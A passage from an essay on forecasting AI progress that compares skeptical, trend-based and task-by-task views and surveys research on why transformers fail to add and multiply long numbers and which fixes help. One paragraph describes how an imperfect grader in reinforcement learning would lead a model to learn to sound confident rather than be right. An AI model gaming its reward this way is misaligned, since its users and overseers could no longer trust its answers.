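where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, some milestones would arrive several years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The model assumes that compute, and not research labor, limits progress, so it would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models and call the evidence limited.

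A trend-based forecaster can answer this objection by forecasting the inputs first. In March 2025 Todd named four inputs: initial training on text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation while a model answers, and software that lets the model act over many steps. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028.

A forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Over three years, the two rates produce forecasts one unit apart, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

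### Abilities outside the aggregate

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a harder problem in 2021, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss cannot fall below a certain floor. If most of what people mean by general intelligence depends on the last small reduction in loss above that floor, loss could fall as predicted for years without models gaining those abilities.

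Composite indexes have a milder form of this weakness. Ho and colleagues say that their index probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of economically useful work. An average also hides abilities that lag behind. If one of 38 equally weighted abilities stayed at zero while the others improved, it would slow the average's rise by less than 3 percent.

Defenders can reply that abilities tend to improve together. Ho and colleagues' benchmark-based index accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But both measures consist of tasks that someone can score, so their agreement is weak evidence about abilities that neither covers. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters earned their record on capabilities by "taking log-linear graphs seriously", and that they have no such graph for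 predicting how governments or voters will respond to AI.

### The next prominent failure

Suppose that early in 2027 someone shows that the best models cannot do a task that most children find easy. On the trend-based view, the models of 2028 or 2029 should be able to do it, including new, unpublished versions, and aggregate progress should stay close to its trend line in the meantime. The view does not predict which fix will work. Critics should also have found new failures by then, but these would not be evidence for either side.

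A fair test of the trend-based view would start with a list of current failures, including some that are hard to measure. Forecasters would agree on how hard testers must try to get a model to succeed, and would keep some versions of each task secret. A failure would count as fixed only if the model also succeeded on the secret versions. If most of the failures remained after three or four years of rising aggregate scores, single failures would deserve much more weight than this view gives them. The view would also lose support if aggregate scores leveled off while compute and research effort kept growing at their old rates.

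## The task-by-task view: progress depends on format, data and checkable answers

Skeptics read a failure at long multiplication as a sign of general weakness, while trend-based forecasters average it with results on other tasks. A third view is that neither the failure nor its repair is much evidence about reasoning in general. On this view, a task's difficulty depends on the kind of model, the format of the problem and the training, so a hard task can become easy when one of these changes. Predicting whether a failure will last therefore requires judging which of them is likely to change for that task.

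### Where the difficulty lies

Arithmetic illustrates this well because researchers can make the same sums or products easier for a model to learn in several ways. They can change the representation by reversing the digits, the architecture by using relative position encoding, or the training signal by training on intermediate steps.

Zichao Wei (2026) formalizes the idea for representation and architecture in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, and supports it with a tiny network that multiplies very long numbers laid out on a grid. Five other architectures failed on the same grid, so a better format does not help every model.

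The idea alone is too weak to forecast with, because any task a computer can do is easy for some machine in some format. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly, but that isn't evidence about language models. Wei therefore calls a difficulty an artifact only if the alternative has simpler rules and generalizes better. A forecaster also needs a reason to think that somebody will make the change in the systems the forecast covers, before the forecast's date. The usual reason is that developers can easily tell right answers from wrong ones.

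### Learning by practice

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He wrote that someone in the 1980s predicting which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a programmer could specify the steps, as in typing or bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy thinks the most useful question is whether a computer can check the result. "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify", he wrote, using his name for programs produced by training rather than written by a programmer. A model can practice a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one.

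The training method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. If a model has a 1 percent chance of getting a long product right, its chance of at least one right answer in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. A program identifies the right answers, training makes the tokens that led to them more likely, and the next round starts from a higher success rate. Nobody has to write out the working for the model to copy. In a review of 2025 quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy said that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations, as long multiplication requires. The method needs at least one right answer to reward, so developers have to include problems that the model can sometimes solve.

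Other tasks allow this kind of practice to very different degrees:

| Task | What checks an attempt | Time to a verdict | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | a short program | almost none | nothing |
| Writing code | automated tests | seconds to hours | faults that no test covers |
| Formal proof | a proof checker such as Lean | usually seconds or minutes | whether the formal statement is the intended one |
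| Choosing a research direction | the outcome of the research | months or years | whether another direction would have gone better |

Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, calls the general pattern the "verifier's rule": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He supports it by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so there are few of them to compare with.

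In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner's first reason for expecting AI to stay uneven was that some tasks are harder to check than others. Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. One of her examples is planning a child's summer, with camps of different lengths, mixed reviews, and friends who are going to only some of the camps. Parents manage this without special intellectual gifts, but it is hard to write a program that scores the plan.

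Her other reasons have little to do with checking. A programmer can paste a code base into a prompt, but a colleague of hers who manages grants relies on outdated documents, awkward web portals and knowing whom to call. In some settings, opponents try to make the system fail, and some work is physical. Arithmetic is easy on all these counts as well, because the prompt contains the entire problem, nobody interferes and the answer is text, so it is about as favorable a case for AI as one could design.

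### Why arithmetic was likely to be fixed

In 2023, a forecaster with this view would have expected developers to fix GPT-4's failure at multiplication once they worked on it, because the answers are very easy to check.

Developers could also avoid the problem of length generalization by training a model on problems as long as those it will be tested on. If they train it to multiply 20-digit numbers, a test on 20-digit numbers is no longer out-of-distribution. Passing that test wouldn't show that the model has learned the rule, but it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether models will get the products right. This approach doesn't work for year-long research projects, because few examples exist and each takes a year to check.

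Being able to check answers automatically helps predict which failures will be fixed, but it helps much less in predicting when. A computer could check multiplication as easily in 2020 as in 2026, yet models failed at it for years. Developers then learned to use such checks to train language models, and Karpathy says this became a major stage of training in 2025. The improvement in multiplication fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the companies have not disclosed how much arithmetic their training included.

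On this reading, the multiplication story supports optimism about code and formal proof but hardly any about choosing research directions. Recent work by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, fits this pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies that completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding existing software or finding security holes. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modeling adversaries. Cotra notes that agents did better on some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, than their measured time horizons suggested.

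OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write for its researchers, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue. This is weaker evidence, because researchers may keep those decisions even when an agent could make them well.

### Can the view be wrong?

Someone who holds this view can appeal to so many conditions that they can explain almost any result afterwards. Code is among the easiest things to check, yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A defender can answer, and may well be right, that this code depends on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that is hard to put in a prompt. But if the agents had succeeded, the same defender would have credited automated tests.

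Karpathy's later additions make the problem worse. According to notes by the blogger dsebastien, Karpathy now also considers whether companies find a task economically worth training on, and says the account is still incomplete. Any failure on a checkable task can then be explained by saying that no company found the task worth training on.

The remedy is to rate tasks before seeing any results. Raters who don't know the models' scores could record how long it takes to check an answer, what the check costs and how often two checkers agree. If those ratings failed to predict which tasks improved most over the next two years, the view would be wrong. Another claim in the notes, that new investment in training on a domain makes models reliable there within one release cycle, could be tested more quickly.

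Larger models and written-out reasoning improved arithmetic, programming, science questions and much else together, which is why a single index of capability works as well as it does. This is another difficulty for the task-by-task view, because if each failure had its own cause, we would expect each to need its own fix.

Defenders can accept this, because writing out steps changes the format for every task at once, and a training method that works on any checkable task will improve many of them together. Karpathy says that progress on tasks without a check has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to generalize from other training. The main dispute is over how much generalizes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review considers this the central question about METR's latest results.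 If a model trained only on mathematics and code also becomes better at judging research ideas, the distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks loses most of its value for forecasting.

The set of tasks with checkable answers can also grow. An expert has to check a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose, but a computer can check the same proof written in Lean. As language models get better at grading, they could make essays, designs and research plans easier to check by scoring each attempt against written criteria.

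Whether this works depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard task and gets 1 percent right. The grader passes all 100 right answers, but also 495 (5 percent) of the wrong ones, so about five out of six rewarded answers are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are random, training can still average them out, because a right answer is 20 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. If the grader tends to pass wrong answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident.

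Developers can find such errors only by comparing grades with the truth, which takes a long time to learn for research directions. They could avoid some of the delay by asking a model which of two past experiments with known results worked. That would teach the model to choose among the kinds of experiment people have already tried, but it is less clear that it would teach the model to recognize a promising idea unlike any of them.

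### A gap that stays or widens

This view's distinct prediction is that the gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them will persist or widen. The gap can widen even if progress on the second kind is fast. Suppose time horizons on checkable tasks double three times a year, roughly the pace that METR's original chart showed. Suppose also that half of this progress carries over to tasks that are hard to check, and that imitation and human feedback add another half a doubling a year. Horizons on the hard-to-check tasks would then double twice a year, which is very fast, but the ratio between the two horizons would still double every year.

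Measuring the gap requires a scale without a ceiling, because on a percentage scale the gap would shrink once scores on the checkable tasks came close to 100 percent, even if nothing else had changed.

Nathan Lambert (2026) makes this kind of forecast in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of AI chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

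The evidence so far is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. But much of this internal work is programming, so the gap may be due more to missing context than to a lack of checkable answers. On the other side, Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models' designs for new evaluations "borderline above the bar" in November 2026, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

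| | Skeptical view | Trend-based view | Task-by-task view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new failure with checkable answers | returns on longer or less familiar problems | passes within a few years | passes once developers train on the task |
| A new failure without checkable answers | lasts | passes within a few years | lasts much longer, unless someone finds a way to check |
| The gap between the two kinds of task | matters little, since both need procedures that the models lack | closes as the weaker abilities catch up | persists or widens |

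Toner objects to following a trend to its end point and ignoring what happens on the way. Her main example is a chart in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. She would rather ask which abilities arrive first and how many years separate them. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most things, and that it could be very disruptive well before then.

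Some forecasters expect the unevenness to end once AI can do AI research, because the systems could then repair their own weaknesses. On the task-by-task view, this argument assumes the point in dispute, that AI will become good at tasks that are hard to check, since research includes deciding which weakness to study and judging whether an idea is promising. It would be strong evidence against the task-by-task view if, by the end of 2028, models chose research projects as well as senior researchers do and nobody had found a new way to grade those choices.

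## What goes wrong when the numbers get longer

The three views disagree first about why models fail on long sums. If models cannot follow a procedure, the skeptics may be right about reasoning in general. If they follow the procedure but apply it to the wrong digits, the problem is narrower and a targeted fix may be enough.

Adding two numbers involves three jobs: finding the two digits that belong in a column, adding them, and passing on the carry. A slip in any of them spoils the answer, so an exact-match score cannot tell them apart, but the wrong answer itself often can. For 457 + 368 = 825, typical slips look like this:

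| Job | What grows with the numbers | Example of a slip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the digits | the number of places to choose from | shifting 368 one column to the left | 4137 |
| Adding them | nothing | taking 7 + 8 to be 14 | 824 |
| Passing on the carry | the longest possible run of carries | dropping the carry from the units | 815 |

Adding the digits gets no harder in longer sums, so the likely causes are the other two jobs.

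### Places that held no digits in training

Jelassi and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20. Every model was perfect on new five-digit sums. With absolute position encoding, the best model got 3.1 percent of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. With relative encoding, the best model at 15 digits got 98.3 percent right at that length and 18.2 percent at 20 digits. A different model did best at 20 digits, with 21.3 percent, and got 97.2 percent at 15.

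These models read the whole sum and predict all the digits of the answer together. Blanks fill up the shorter numbers so that every input has the same number of places. A small version with three places per number shows what this does:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 12 + 39 | 1 | 2 | blank | + | 3 | 9 | blank |
| Test: 999 + 345 | 9 | 9 | 9 | + | 3 | 4 | 5 |

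An absolute encoding labels each place with a list of numbers called a position vector. In this example, training never combines the vectors for places 3 and 7 with a digit, so the model can only learn that those places are blank. In the real experiment, the same was true of the sixth and later places of each number. Without blanks, the vectors for the extra places would get no training and would keep their random starting values.

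Relative encoding avoids the problem because matching digits are four places apart in both rows of the table. A model that has learned to combine digits four places apart can do the same for the third column. The blanks help by keeping this distance fixed, since it would otherwise grow with the length of the numbers.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a single attention head that uses only position. When the correct place is one whose vector was not trained, the head selects it no more often than chance. In a simulation with nine such places, chance was 11 percent, and the head selected the right one 3.4 percent of the time because it usually selected something else entirely. The theory does not cover addition, where the digits also influence attention.

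But untrained vectors cannot be the whole explanation. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) shifted their training examples around the input to train every position vector. Their models still did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than the training examples. Yet the same kind of model, trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100.

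A model can continue counting if it knows the last number it wrote and where to stop, but to add two numbers it has to work out where the first one ends and then find the digits at the same position in both. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues argue that a transformer has no natural way to calculate these positions for numbers of every length, so a method it learns for 20 digits may not work for 50.

Jelassi and colleagues also found that a model can still read digits in unfamiliar positions. When they asked only for the last two digits of a sum, a model with absolute encoding got 73.3 percent of ten-digit problems right. They concluded that an important part of the difficulty is that the answer gets longer as the numbers do.

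### How much carries matter

Carries did not cause the failure of models with absolute encoding on longer numbers. Carries are the only thing that connects one column to the next, so Jelassi and colleagues tested their role by training models on addition without them, in which 99 and 35 give 24. Models with absolute encoding still failed on longer numbers, and models with relative encoding still succeeded.

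Carries could still explain why relative encoding breaks down at 20 digits. In a model that got 57 percent of 20-digit sums right, almost all the failures were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. But about 98 percent of random 20-digit sums fit that description, so almost all the failures would fit it even if carries didn't matter. Sums with very few carries may have been easier for the model, but beyond that point, more carries and longer runs of them made no difference, which is odd if each carry is another chance to go wrong.

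Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 40 digits and found about as many errors in columns that received a carry as in columns that didn't. This is consistent with carries making no difference, since about half the columns in a random sum receive one. When they trained models on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11, a common mistake was to sum the digits next to the correct ones. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side did not help, because the mistakes then moved to neighboring places in the answer.

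However, these models wrote the units digit first, which makes carries easy. Hattie Zhou and colleagues compared this order with the usual one on sums with the longest possible run of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. They labeled the digits in both orders so that the model could match them up. After training on sums of more than 40 digits, most of the models that wrote the units first solved such sums correctly at 50 digits. Models that wrote the leading digit first did not generalize at all. So carries are a much more serious obstacle when the model writes the leading digit first.

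Large commercial models make both kinds of mistake. Bie and colleagues found that many wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In one, the model shifts the digits of one number by a few places. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. A model that ignored carries would also miss them in columns that add up to 15, so the second pattern looks more like an off-by-one error near the threshold. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

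### One failure behind another

A single score can combine several kinds of failure. Shintani separated them in the very small model trained on every two-digit sum. The model got 92 percent of the sums right when they were written in the form 49+07=056. When Shintani added a zero to the front of every number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 percent.

The sums were the same, but the plus sign had moved from the third character to the fourth and the equals sign from the sixth to the eighth. The last three characters of the answer now fell in positions that no training example had reached. Of the remedies Shintani tried, only training on both layouts helped much. It raised accuracy on the longer layout to 44 percent, but accuracy on the original layout dropped to 59 percent.

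Models trained on both layouts still failed to add three-digit numbers because they set the hundreds digit of the sum using only the carry from the tens column. In every training example, both numbers were below 100, so the hundreds digit was 1 if the tens column carried and 0 if it did not. Copying the carry always worked, and the models never had to add digits in the hundreds column. Training on examples that contradicted this rule reversed the model's preference for it, while repeating the same amount of old data did not.

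After that repair, the model got the top two digits right in 69 percent of the three-digit sums in which nothing carried into the hundreds. It also got both lower digits right in only 5 percent of those cases. Shintani calls this a failure of recomposition, in which the model had the right upper digits but could not attach the right lower ones to them. Training it on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones worked best, bringing accuracy to between 54 and 70 percent, depending on the type of sum.

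When a somewhat larger model with the same training got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, nearly always only the tens digit was wrong. The tens digit tended to be too low when the column did not carry and too high when it did. Extra examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 percent.

| Failure | Extra training data that helped | Effect on accuracy |
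|---|---|---|
| New layout | the same sums with an added zero | 0.08% to 44% on the new layout |
| Hundreds digit as carry flag | sums that contradict the flag rule | 0% to 3% on sums with no carry into the hundreds |
| Lower digits do not match upper ones | lower digits taught with correct upper ones | 31% to 54% on the same type of sum, against equal amounts of other data |
| Tens digit too high or too low | examples aimed at the tens digit | 66% to 82% on sums that carry into the thousands |

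Someone had to diagnose each failure before choosing the data that repaired it. These models also have only one or two layers, so larger models may not fail in the same order. The most general lesson probably comes from the carry flag, which shows that a model can learn a rule that is correct for everything it has seen and useless for anything longer. Ordinary testing would have missed this, because a lookup table for single columns already gets a perfect score on randomly chosen, held-out two-digit sums.

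### Multiplication fails even at a familiar length

Models can fail at multiplication even when they don't have to extrapolate to longer numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Chicago experiment, in which models of 2 and 12 layers given standard training got under 1 percent of four-digit products right, though about 80 percent of the digits in their answers were correct. The test products were no longer than the training ones.

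A column of a product depends on many more digits than a column of a sum. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let rₖ₋₁ be the carry into column k. The column total is

tₖ = (the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁.

The digit to write is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. In 9999 × 9999, column 3 adds four products and passes on a carry of 35, while the carry when adding two numbers is never more than 1.

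The model with standard training first learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the third lowest. It never learned the four middle digits. Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the input and found that some changes that should have affected the middle digits of the model's answer did not. They concluded that training had settled into a solution that small adjustments could not improve, even though a much better one existed.

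A better solution exists, since two other training methods found one in a model with only two layers. The first, implicit chain of thought, starts with examples that include written working. After each pass through the data, eight more tokens of the working are deleted, until only the question and the answer remain. The model then got every test product right. The second method adds an auxiliary loss, which also trains the model to predict tₖ from its internal state as it writes each digit. That model reached 99 percent accuracy without seeing any written working.

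Bai and colleagues then examined how the first of these successful models multiplies. In its first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various places in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current column. For the third digit from the right, these are a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, along with the earlier products that determine the carry. Column totals were also much easier to recover from this model's internal state than from the failed model's.

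Standard training had therefore not taught the model to store partial results and retrieve them later. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar diagnosis. In its model for multiplying by a single digit, attention covered three neighboring digits at a time, but a run of carries can involve four or more. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that wrote out its working and got the single-digit products right, but failed when it had to add them all in one step.

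A very small change of format can greatly improve accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer that wrote only the answer got 1 percent of four-digit products right, but 89 percent when there was a space between the digits. The space gives the model an extra position at which to work on each carry, without adding any information about multiplication. The remaining wrong digits were off by one, as one would expect from a slightly wrong carry. This failure is hard to describe as an inability to reason, since adding spaces mostly fixes it.

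### How much a better layout can supply

Zichao Wei took the change of format much further with a 321-parameter network that learned to multiply binary numbers on a grid. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). It made no mistakes, but Wei ran only 50 tests at each of the longer lengths, so the true error rate there could still be a few percent.

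The network is a cellular automaton, which updates every cell in the grid by the same rule, using only neighboring cells. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At every step, values outside the first column move one cell diagonally toward it. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder of its value after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. When the values stop changing, the first column contains the answer.

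Most of the algorithm was in place before the network learned anything. The grid already contained every single-bit product, arranged so that diagonal moves bring the right ones together. Wei trained the network on grids partway through a calculation, each paired with the correct next state computed with the true rule, so it never had to infer the steps from final answers. An additional input marked each value as odd or even, which is the information needed to handle a carry in binary. After each step, the system rounded every value to a whole number, so small errors could not build up. The network could also run for as many steps as it needed, and it ran for 4,106 on the longest numbers.

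Only one small local rule remained to be learned. The result shows that multiplication can consist entirely of simple local steps, as Wei claims, but not that a network can learn those steps from problems and answers alone.

The five other architectures that failed on this grid had the same step-by-step training. Wei reports that each predicted single steps perfectly and failed only when it had to repeat them. This cannot be quite right for one of the five, which processes every cell in isolation and so receives no information from neighboring cells. The transformers' failure is more informative. Wei attributes it to attention spreading over the whole grid, which turns a pattern learned on a small grid into noise on a large one. Even when training supplies every intermediate step, a network may be unable to repeat the steps reliably.

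### Predicting which tasks will extend to longer inputs

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict whether a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. They used RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer. A program can change every token at once or combine information from earlier tokens at each position. It cannot contain loops, because the number of layers is fixed. Their version, RASP-L, also restricts calculations with positions. For example, a program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot halve a position to find the middle of the input.

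According to their RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer could do the task correctly at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can describe how.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Shintani's carry flag shows what happens without the third condition, since "write the carry" is a simpler rule that fits all the data.

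Two copying tasks illustrate the second condition. To copy "a c d b", a model can find the letter it has just written in the original string and write the next one. This works at any length if no letter occurs twice, and models trained on strings of up to 40 letters copied strings of 50 perfectly. In "a b a b a", the last letter written has several matches, so the model has to keep track of its exact position, and it failed on longer strings. Models also generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol, but not on addition or parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even.

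Some less obvious predictions of the conjecture also held. A scratchpad should hurt if its steps need a longer program than the original task, and one natural-looking scratchpad did make it harder for models to find the most common symbol. More varied training data should help when the program is harder, and labeled addition in the ordinary order also generalized once the training sums included long runs of carries as often as short ones.

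A forecaster should still be careful about using RASP-L programs to separate easy tasks from hard ones. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes the hard tasks as those with no known RASP-L program, and someone may yet find one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer begins training as a chaotic mixture of many computations, so it may not easily learn an easy task's short program.

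Later work turned part of the conjecture into theorems. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealized model of learning, transformers generalize to longer inputs on a broad class of tasks, including those expressible in C-RASP, a related language based on counting. In this model, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs eventually settles on the same algorithm. The theorem does not specify how long the inputs have to be before this happens.

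In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs of depth two. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have shown no algorithm can do.

The result is better for transformers that store their numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do. A training length that grows exponentially with the size of the program is always enough, and in the worst case necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) similarly proves that if two such transformers give the same output on every input up to a certain length, they also do so on all longer inputs. These guarantees assume that the learner sees and perfectly fits every input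 up to the required length. There are nearly 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, so no one could train a model on all of them.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) nevertheless calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account available. A forecaster can use the framework to sort tasks into those likely and unlikely to extend to longer inputs, but not to determine whether training on 40-digit sums will be enough for 100-digit ones.

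### What each view can claim

Skeptics were right that many of these models had not learned the general procedure. The carry flag is a clear case of a rule that merely fits the examples, and Bai's larger model got stuck like the smaller one. In a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, cited by Andy Yang and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers. The evidence supports the skeptics' conclusion that such failures will last much less strongly. Bai's two-layer network could multiply after a different kind of training, and the most common failure in the addition experiments was in finding the right digits.

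Forecasters who extrapolate from model size get little help from these experiments, because making the models larger did not fix the failure in either Bai's or Nogueira's. But Nogueira and colleagues saw models generalize to 60 digits after training on 30, so longer training examples helped even though larger models had not. That fits the trend-based view, though the experiments don't suggest when a fix would reach general models.

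The task-by-task view explains the evidence best. Spaces between digits, a different order of writing and a record of the column totals each turned failure into success on the same arithmetic. The weakness of this view is that most of these changes came from people who already knew how to multiply or add. Bai and colleagues could give their model the correct column totals because any computer can calculate them. For a problem that nobody has solved, there are no correct intermediate results to give, so a model would have to find useful steps for itself. The standard training in these experiments did not lead models to do that.

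## Fixes designed for arithmetic, and whether they taught the algorithm

Standard training left models unable to find the right digits in long numbers, so researchers began to supply what was missing. Some of their fixes rewrite the sum, and others change how the model numbers its tokens. This is how 42 + 39 = 81 looks under each:

| Fix | What the model works with | What the fix supplies |
|---|---|---|
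| Reversed format | 24+93=18 | the order in which to work |
| Index hints | a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 | a label for each column |
| Randomized positions | 24+93=18, with tokens numbered 3, 8, 15, 16, 29, 40, 41, 57 | practice with high position numbers |
| FIRE | 24+93=18, with distances rescaled to between 0 and 1 | distances that stay in a familiar range |
| Abacus embeddings | 24+93=18, with tokens numbered 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | a column number for each digit |
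| Position coupling with a scratchpad | 042+039=000>240>180 | column numbers and running totals |

### Labels, random positions and FIRE

Reversing the digits lets the model write the ones digit first and use each carry right after computing it. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues found that this worked better than the ordinary order with every position encoding they tried. Training accuracy rose gradually with the ordinary order but jumped suddenly with the reversed one.

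Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which put the same label in front of digits from the same column, so 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. After writing "b" in the answer, the model can find the 2 and the 9 by looking for the other b's. In reversed order the sum becomes a2b4+a9b3=a1b8, and "a" marks the units. Each training sum uses consecutive labels from a random place in a list of 102, so even short sums give the model practice with late labels.

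Randomized positions address the problem of untrained position vectors. During training, the tokens get increasing random numbers from a range larger than any test will need, so the model has already seen high position numbers when it is tested on a long sum.

FIRE is a relative encoding that turns the distance between two tokens into a fraction:

fraction = log(c × distance + 1) / log(c × position + 1).

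Here "position" is the place of the token that is attending to earlier tokens, and the model learns c. Near the start of a text, a learned minimum replaces the position. A small network converts the fraction into a boost or penalty for attention. In "24+93=", the equals sign is the sixth token, and the two units digits are 5 and 2 places behind it. With c = 1, the fractions are 0.92 and 0.56. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the distances are 201 and 100, far beyond any seen in training on short sums, but the fractions are 1.00 and 0.87.

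FIRE doesn't mark which digits belong together, so the model still needs index hints. Without them, Zhou and colleagues' FIRE models failed in every run even on new 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. The effects of combining fixes are also hard to predict. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but made a similar encoding, KerpleLog, much worse.

### Ten runs that looked the same in training

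Zhou and colleagues used all four fixes in ten runs trained on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best run scored over 98 percent at 100 digits. Every run had close to zero training loss and a perfect score at the lengths seen in training. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that results on longer sums ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to zero at 90.

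The order of the training data also affected accuracy on long sums. In a further experiment with three sets of random starting weights and five data orders, changing the order alone made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy also rose and fell during a single run. Stronger regularization, the usual remedy for models that fit their training data too closely, reduced the variation only a little.

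Inferring an ability from training results can be misleading. A developer who looked only at the loss and at held-out sums of familiar length would have called these ten models equally good, but their performance at 100 digits depended on chance as well as on the training data.

A forecaster can learn less from a headline result when it comes from the best of several runs. If each run has a one in five chance of generalizing, at least one of ten will generalize 89 percent of the time, but a team that trains only one model will fail 80 percent of the time. Picking the best run also uses information from beyond the training lengths, because someone has to test the models on longer sums to find it.

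A single negative result is equally unreliable. Models trained with this recipe to add numbers of up to 10 digits failed on longer ones. Training on up to 20 digits let them add numbers of up to 25 digits, and training on 30 and 40 digits raised that limit to 45 and 100. Someone who had stopped at 10 digits would have concluded that the recipe didn't work. Model size mattered much less than training length. A model with 5 million parameters got 80 percent of 100-digit sums right, more than a model with 268 million did.

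Most of the remaining errors look like slips. Excluding two runs that scored near zero, over 90 percent of the errors at 100 digits were single wrong digits, spread fairly evenly along the answer. The two excluded runs did not have a method that worked at 100 digits, but the others probably did and executed it imperfectly.

### Abacus embeddings and their ceiling

Index hints roughly double the length of the text. McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position encoding instead. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each number, so all units digits share one position vector, all tens digits share the next, and so on.

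In training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and k, usually with k = 100, so the units digits might get position 57 in one batch and position 4 in another. If it always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would never use the vector for the 21st digit. In testing, the numbering always starts at 1.

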